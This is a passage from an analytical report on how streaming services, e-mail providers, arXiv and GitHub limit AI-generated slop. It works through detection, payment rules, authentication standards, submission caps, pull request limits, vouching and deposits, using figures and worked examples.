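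Tubefilter (2026) reports an estimate from outside the company of what still gets through. A group called SlopTracker claims that 49 uploaders of AI music had taken about $2.5 million from real musicians, or about $51,000 per uploader. Unlike Deezer's fraud figures, this claim is about people who actually listened. How much the musicians lost depends on what those people would otherwise have played.

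The main services have chosen different penalties, as Houghton's comparison shows.

| Service | How it identifies AI music | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Its own detector | Labels it, stops recommending it, and refuses to pay for fraudulent streams |
| Tidal | A detector | Pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks |
| Spotify | Upload patterns, listeners' behaviour, declarations and reviewers | Stops recommending spam and AI personas, but pays for genuine streams |
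| Apple Music and Amazon Music | Information from distributors | Mostly sets conditions before a track enters the catalogue |

Tidal's rule is the harshest and depends most on accurate detection, because a false positive costs a musician all income from a song there, including from listeners who sought it out.

### Video and social posts

Video and social platforms have the same options, because their ranking systems decide what most people see and many platforms share advertising money with the people who post. They use these options to different degrees. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, mentions that YouTube Music has introduced AI labels but calls Spotify's approach much stronger. YouTube's rules on sharing advertising money exclude mass-produced and repetitive videos, so a channel can keep such videos online but earn nothing from them. TikTok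 requires people to label realistic AI-made scenes, while Facebook treats slop like any other post.

These measures have very different effects on a mass producer's profit. Suppose someone posts 1,000 AI-made videos that cost 50 cents each to make, and one becomes popular and earns $2,000 in advertising. After $500 in costs, the profit is $1,500. A label that puts off half the viewers still leaves a profit of $500. If the platform stops recommending the account, probably none of the videos becomes popular. If the platform refuses to pay, the producer loses $500 however many people watch.

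Withholding payment deters only people who earn their money from the platform. Those who use AI videos to sell diet pills, build up accounts for resale or spread propaganda earn it elsewhere and care only about reach, so the platform has to limit their distribution or remove them.

Ranking by what viewers enjoy doesn't solve this either, because the hugely popular AI-made video about the ginger cat would presumably do well on any measure of enjoyment. Platforms that earn money from attention have less reason to demote such a video than Deezer has to demote a song that only bots play, since the video brings in advertising while the fraud costs Deezer's paying customers and musicians money.

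### E-mail

Large providers such as Google's Gmail handle so much e-mail that they can set rules for everyone else, even though e-mail has no single owner. A language model can write spam that gets past the early word-based filters, but it can't give the sender a good history, which modern filters rely heavily on.

A provider first has to know who sent a message, since anyone can type a false address into the "From" line. Three standards deal with this:

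- With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving provider checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- With DMARC, the receiving provider checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed either test. The owner publishes an instruction for mail that fails, such as putting it in the spam folder or refusing it.

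A spammer can register a new domain and pass all three authentication tests (SPF, DKIM and DMARC), because they prove only that a message came from the domain it names. But the provider can then link complaints to that domain and use them to judge its later messages. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users to set up all three standards and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%.

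Suppose 2% of recipients report a spammer's messages. After 1,000 messages, the provider has 20 complaints against a domain that should have had fewer than three, and it can send the rest to the spam folder. If each domain lasts for 5,000 messages, a campaign of a million needs 200 domains. At $10 each, they cost $2,000, or a fifth of a cent per message. Using AI to write a million different texts doesn't reduce that cost. The campaign would still be profitable if one recipient in 100,000 lost $500 to the spammer.

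The provider therefore doesn't have to know what share of spam is AI-written, and a rise in that share needn't mean that more spam gets through. E-mail also stayed usable through years when spam made up a far larger share of messages than AI-generated tracks now make up of Deezer's uploads. The mechanism is a good reason to expect the defence to keep working against bulk mail, but only counts of what reaches inboxes could show that it does.

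The filter is weaker against small numbers of messages tailored to their recipients, and AI has made tailoring quick. A fraudster who sends 30 a day from an ordinary Gmail account benefits from the good reputation of Gmail's other users and may never draw enough complaints to stand out. The filter also can't help people whose work requires them to read mail from strangers. An invented vulnerability report sent from a real person's own account passes every test, because the sender is who they claim to be.

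### What a maintainer or editor can't do

A streaming service can put off most decisions about quality indefinitely. If Deezer's software flags a track as suspected AI music, the service stops recommending it, and nobody has to decide whether the song is any good. Storing 42 million unwanted songs costs little compared with paying people to listen to them, which would take 2.1 million hours at three minutes each. A journal, by contrast, can't publish a paper to only a few readers while it waits to see whether they like it, and an unanswered pull request stays in the maintainer's queue. Curl's team could give a suspicious security report lower priority, but if the flaw were real, attackers could use it in the meantime.

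Withholding payment is also easier for a streaming service. Curl stopped paying for reports, but many of its reporters wanted credit or believed they were helping. Researchers who submit papers want publication, which is what journals exist to provide. A streaming service can accept a song without paying for it, so it doesn't have to turn away amateurs who only want their friends to hear their music.

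The biggest difference from filtering security reports is how much one mistake matters to the recipient. Deezer's listeners lose very little if 180 AI songs get past its filter on a day when 90,000 arrive, but a software project that overlooks a single serious vulnerability can put millions of people at risk. Companies that look only at the effect on their customers can therefore accept error rates that would be unacceptable in a security inbox.

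The other kind of mistake is flagging a human musician's song. Dugelay and colleagues warn that such errors can do irreparable financial and reputational harm, and they recommend that services use a detector's score as one piece of evidence for a human decision, never as the only basis for automatic enforcement. Yet Deezer, where two of them work, automatically removes flagged songs from recommendations. Checking every flag by hand would be impractical, because spending one minute on each of 90,000 flagged tracks a day would take 1,500 hours and, at the error rate Deezer claims, would clear at most nine human songs. Appeals take far less work because reviewers look only at songs whose makers object, but appeals help only musicians who find out that their songs were flagged.

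## Limits on who may submit and how much

When filters leave too much for people to judge, a journal or software project that can't delay its decisions can still accept fewer submissions. Curl closed its security inbox for a month, and Google suspended part of its bounty program. In 2026, the paper server arXiv and the code host GitHub stayed open but limited how much each person could submit. Of the two, only arXiv has counts from before and after its limits took effect.

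### ArXiv before the cap

ArXiv is a free website where researchers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers without waiting for peer review. Moderators check that each paper is scholarly and in the right category, but they don't review it. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) reports that there are about 300 moderators, all volunteers. The table combines monthly totals from Cutts; from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced arXiv's cap; and from *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

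| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 17,271 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the cap | 42,152 |

Submissions grew by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024, and by about 40% a year over the next two years. Submissions in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or one for every four or five papers. That month there were about 135 papers per moderator. At five minutes per paper, that is 11 hours of unpaid work for each moderator, and doubtful papers presumably take much longer.

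The growth was uneven. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post criticising the cap, writes that arXiv's category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026) gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole. That can't be right if computer science made up at least a third of arXiv's papers in 2024, because its submissions in September 2026 would then have exceeded arXiv's total for that month.

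The cap followed three narrower rules. The Decoder reported that in autumn 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless authors could prove that a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv complained that many such papers were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule saves moderators from judging these papers by passing the work to peer reviewers, who are also short of time. An unknown author with a good position paper has to wait for peer review before posting it on arXiv.

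In January 2026 arXiv began to require first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Until then an academic e-mail address had been enough. In May it announced a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contained clear proof that they hadn't checked an AI's output. According to CERN Courier (2026), such proof includes references to papers that don't exist and chatbot remarks to the author, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. This standard should make wrongful bans rare, but authors can avoid a ban by proofreading their papers before submission. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

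Moderators were also rejecting more papers. A graph from Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, published by Data & Society, shows the rejection rate rising from 2023 to September 2025. Submissions still reached what was then a record in September 2026, with all three rules in force. Nobody knows how many people the rules put off, so submissions might have been higher without them.

### Two papers a month

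Since 1 October 2026 a person may submit up to two papers to arXiv per calendar month, in any field, and have up to three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count toward the allowance because moderators have spent time on them, but papers that the author withdraws before arXiv announces them don't. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific authors at their discretion, but a fixed limit for everyone is new.

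October's total was 4.4% higher than September's. October has one more day, but both months had 22 weekdays. Submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month over the previous two years. At that rate, October would have had about 41,500 submissions without a cap. The actual total was slightly higher, so one month of data gives no sign that the cap reduced submissions.

A cap on papers per person doesn't limit the number of people submitting, and AI helps people write a first paper as well as a tenth, so total submissions can keep growing under a cap. In an invented example, 24,000 people send one paper a month, 5,000 send two and 1,000 send six, for a total of 40,000 papers. A cap of two a month removes two thirds of the papers from the most prolific group but reduces the total only to 36,000. If the number of people submitting then grows by 2.8% a month, the total is back at 40,000 within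 four months.

The cap also applies only to the person who uploads the paper. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Five co-authors who take turns can upload ten papers a month. Avasthi notes that arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate, and that coordinating works just as well for a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale.

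ArXiv could have counted every author on a paper, as some conferences do, but that can penalise people who obeyed the limit. Cao and colleagues (2025) analysed such caps mathematically in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*. Suppose a conference allows two papers per author, and a professor has three, each with a different student who has no other paper. Whichever paper the conference rejects, a student who obeyed the rule loses their only submission. Cao and colleagues prove that once there are more than three authors, a conference may be unable to enforce the cap without harming someone innocent, and they worry most about researchers early in their careers. They propose a fairer way to choose which papers to reject and compare it with the system that CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, used in 2025. ArXiv's limit avoids this problem because it counts only the uploader,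 but groups can get around it by rotating who uploads.

The cap may still help moderators even as the total rises. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time, so other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. If papers from the 1,000 prolific people in the example take three times as long to check as anyone else's, the cap cuts moderators' work by 23% and submissions by 10%.

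A longer series could test this, but it would need more than monthly totals:

- A forecast of what would have happened without the cap, built from several years of data so that conference deadlines and holidays don't mislead. Comparing October with September can't provide that.
- The number of papers per uploader and per named author. If the first falls and the second doesn't, groups are rotating uploaders.
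- Rejections, support tickets and the days a paper waits before it appears. These are closer than the total to what arXiv wants to improve.
- Submissions to other servers, since a paper that arXiv turns away may simply go elsewhere. OSF Preprints, a general server, is not an option, because it paused submissions indefinitely in August 2025.

Even then, the cause would be hard to isolate. ArXiv applied the cap to all fields on the same day, leaving no uncapped group for comparison, and it intends to improve its moderation tools in the meantime. If it had started with only the artificial intelligence category, the other categories could have served as a rough control.

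### The objection about volunteer hours

Avasthi objects to the reasoning behind the cap. Before AI, the effort of writing limited how many papers anyone could submit. ArXiv has replaced that limit with one based on its volunteers' time, so the amount of science that enters the record each month now depends on how much people can review, however much research is being done. Researchers who use AI and automated laboratories well will reach the cap first. Avasthi would prefer arXiv to use machines to check papers, starting with whether they include data, code and records of how the work was done.

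This is a strong argument for the long run, because automatic checks work best when the sender has to supply something to check, as laboratory tests of AI judges showed. But arXiv would have to build such a system and persuade authors in dozens of fields to use it, and moderators had 40,363 papers to deal with in September. The papers that arXiv complains about would also be hard to detect this way, because they are often thin or cover a small slice of one study, and such papers can still have good data.

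Avasthi's examples of those hurt by the cap include a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. The laboratory probably has other members who can upload the third paper. The student has nobody to share the uploads with and must spread four chapters over two months. A few weeks' delay is a minor problem for most people, although it could matter in a race to be first or before a conference deadline. Counting rejected papers toward the cap may do more harm, because a beginner who is unsure what moderators will accept risks half a month's allowance on each attempt.

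So if the cap helps at all, it probably reduces the time moderators spend and the backlog. It keeps arXiv open to strangers, but solo authors and people without well-connected co-authors bear most of the burden, and they often have trouble finding an endorser too.

### GitHub's limit on open pull requests

On 17 June 2026, GitHub introduced a limit on how many pull requests an outsider may have open in a project at once, rather than how many they may send in a month. Drafts don't count towards the limit, but pull requests opened by a person's AI agent do. GitHub later let organisations apply one setting to all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*).

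The limit becomes stricter as a project falls behind. If maintainers decide on every pull request within a day, someone limited to three open pull requests can send about 90 a month. If decisions take a month, the same person can send three. Unlike arXiv, a project therefore doesn't need to estimate its own review capacity. But a newcomer whose pull requests sit unread can't submit another to that project without withdrawing one.

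The limit hardly affects people who send one bad change and disappear. In the keyword study by Raskin and colleagues, 1,074 people had opened the 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop. Even a limit of one open pull request would have let each person's first one through, so it could have stopped at most 40% of these pull requests. The limit also doesn't stop a person from sending one change to each of 300 projects. GitHub acknowledges this and says it is exploring ways to catch it.

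GitHub presents the limit as a response to volume. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by the summer of 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports 1.3 billion merges in the year to the end of September, an average of 108 million a month. It also reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, and that their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%.

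These figures show that review work has grown, but they don't measure slop. Maintainers reject nearly all the pull requests they label as slop, so even a large increase in slop would barely change the number merged. Much of the growth must also have come from outside the large public projects, because the ones that Afroz and colleagues followed received only slightly more pull requests in 2025 than past trends predicted.

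The evidence that the limit works is what maintainers told GitHub. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, said the limit made the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, said enthusiastic users sent many pull requests that needed nearly identical review, and that the limit kept these to a manageable number. Vincent Koc of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, said the project previously had to write its own anti-spam bots. GitHub chose these quotations for an article promoting the feature, and none of the three gives a figure for its effect.

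GitHub's *Stacked pull requests generally available* (2026) reported on 6 October that projects using a feature that splits a large change into smaller ones had merged 9% more code than comparable projects. The feature had been in public preview for about ten weeks. The pull request limit is older, but GitHub doesn't seem to have published comparable results for it. Researchers could study the limit's effects because projects switched it on at different times and many never did. They could compare backlogs, waiting times and newcomers' merge rates in the two groups before and after.

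DataFusion is the only project with some public evidence. It limited outsiders to three submissions each, but the total kept rising as the number of first-time contributors grew rapidly. As with arXiv, a per-person limit can't stop the total from rising when more people submit.

Since 28 October, GitHub has let projects exempt from the limit anyone whose account has reached a certain age or who has already had a certain number of pull requests merged in that project (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). A spammer can wait for an account to age, but a maintainer has to approve a change before it is merged. People with new accounts can still contribute, only more slowly, which burdens beginners much less than the outright block that Hugging Face considered and rejected.

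### Invitations and vouching

Some projects accept contributions only from people they know. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes how a project can limit pull requests to its collaborators or turn them off, which also hides the existing ones. Since June, projects can restrict issues in the same way. Chiang considers restricting issues more serious, because people who can't write code mainly use issues to report what is broken.

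Closing the submission channel improves three of the five measures, because almost no slop gets through and there is little left to review or queue. But it also blocks good contributions, such as bug reports, without leaving any record of them. A submission that a filter wrongly rejects still appears among the project's rejected items, where somebody might notice the mistake.

Vouching restricts who may contribute but still lets newcomers in. Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch, which GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* calls experimental, lets people take part in a project only after a trusted maintainer has vouched for them. Ghostty, a terminal program, asks newcomers to discuss a change before sending any code, which GitHub describes as a form of invitation. The idea is older than AI. Linux kernel developers have long worked through a web of trust, and Advogato, an early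 community site for programmers, calculated how far its members trusted one another. ArXiv's endorsements apply the idea to researchers.

Vouching means judging each person once instead of judging every submission. This saves time if people behave consistently, but someone who fools one sponsor can then submit a thousand AI-written changes. Maintainers must also make time to talk to strangers, or the scheme will shut out people without contacts, such as self-taught programmers or researchers at small universities. Maintainers had already merged an unusually small share of newcomers' pull requests in 2025.

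Chiang warns against treating such restrictions as a security measure. The attackers behind the backdoor in the compression tool xz and the Shai-Hulud worm released malicious code from accounts the projects already trusted. Limits on strangers reduce the volume of submissions, but a project still needs people to review what trusted members do. Chiang would like outsiders to help by reviewing changes and writing tests that reproduce problems, and projects to credit this work as a contribution.

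### Deposits and bans on AI

A deposit charges people who send junk and refunds everyone else. Curl's lead developer considered the idea but dropped it, so its effect can only be estimated. Suppose curl required a $20 deposit for each security report and refunded it whenever the report described a real mistake in the code. Someone whose reports succeed one time in 200 would lose an average of $19.90 per report. The reports curl received in 2026 were much better, but only about 58% described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, so a typical reporter would still lose an average of $8.40 per report. If curl refunded only vulnerabilities, the average loss would be about $17.

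Few people would risk a $20 deposit to help a free program. Curl could refund the deposit for every report made in good faith, but somebody would then have to judge good faith and answer complaints, which would take up the time the deposit was meant to save. A deposit should reduce both slop and backlog, but it is most likely to burden honest beginners, who make more mistakes, and people for whom $20 is a lot of money or who have no way to send it.

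A ban on AI contributions imposes no requirements on people who don't use AI. Chiang cites Open Source Says No, a website that tracks projects' policies on AI. On 20 November, 24 of the 221 large or widely used projects it listed banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accept AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review. These projects aren't a random sample, so the figures don't show how common bans are in open source generally.

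A ban on AI use is hard to enforce because a maintainer needs either a reliable way to detect AI use or an honest contributor. Few contributors whose pull requests were labelled as slop had disclosed their use of AI, and more than a fifth of the surveyed ICML reviewers under a total ban admitted to breaking it. A ban does give maintainers a quick reason to close a pull request without arguing about its merits. This saves minutes, but it blocks good AI-assisted work by anyone who obeys the ban or admits to using AI. Curl in late 2026 would lose nearly all its accurate security reports if reporters followed such a rule. Projects that ban AI for other reasons, such as copyright or a wish to teach beginners, may accept that loss.

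### Rationing or failure

One view is that these limits are ordinary rationing. Human attention is scarce whether submissions are good or bad, and a project that receives more accurate reports than it can read has to choose among them. A published limit at least treats people alike, whereas an overloaded moderator decides by mood or chance who waits. A limit also makes senders pick out their best work before anyone else spends time on it. IT Brief New Zealand quotes a maintainer who asked how much time to give "something that you didn't spend any time on". Cutts adds that publishing papers is not the same as scientific progress. A similar case is a pen-pal app that deliberately delays letters, whose users write less often and think more about what they write.

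The other view is that institutions restrict honest people because they can't identify the dishonest ones. ArXiv believes that a fairly small group of authors causes most of the trouble, yet it capped everyone. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and procedures, and Avasthi points out that the announcement gives no criteria for lifting it. The timing also fits this view, since each new arXiv restriction came within months of the last. GitHub admits that restrictions can disproportionately affect well-meaning first-time contributors.

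Which view is right depends on whether the limit would still be useful if the filter made no mistakes. It would be at curl, where maintainers were struggling with real bugs by 2026, and at Homebrew, where the extra pull requests came from enthusiasts. ArXiv is closer to the second view, since a perfect filter would remove the thin and careless papers its moderators complain about and save the time spent on them. But if submissions keep growing at 40% a year, arXiv will receive about 80,000 a month by September 2028, and moderators who have to look at each one would need limits even if all the papers were good.
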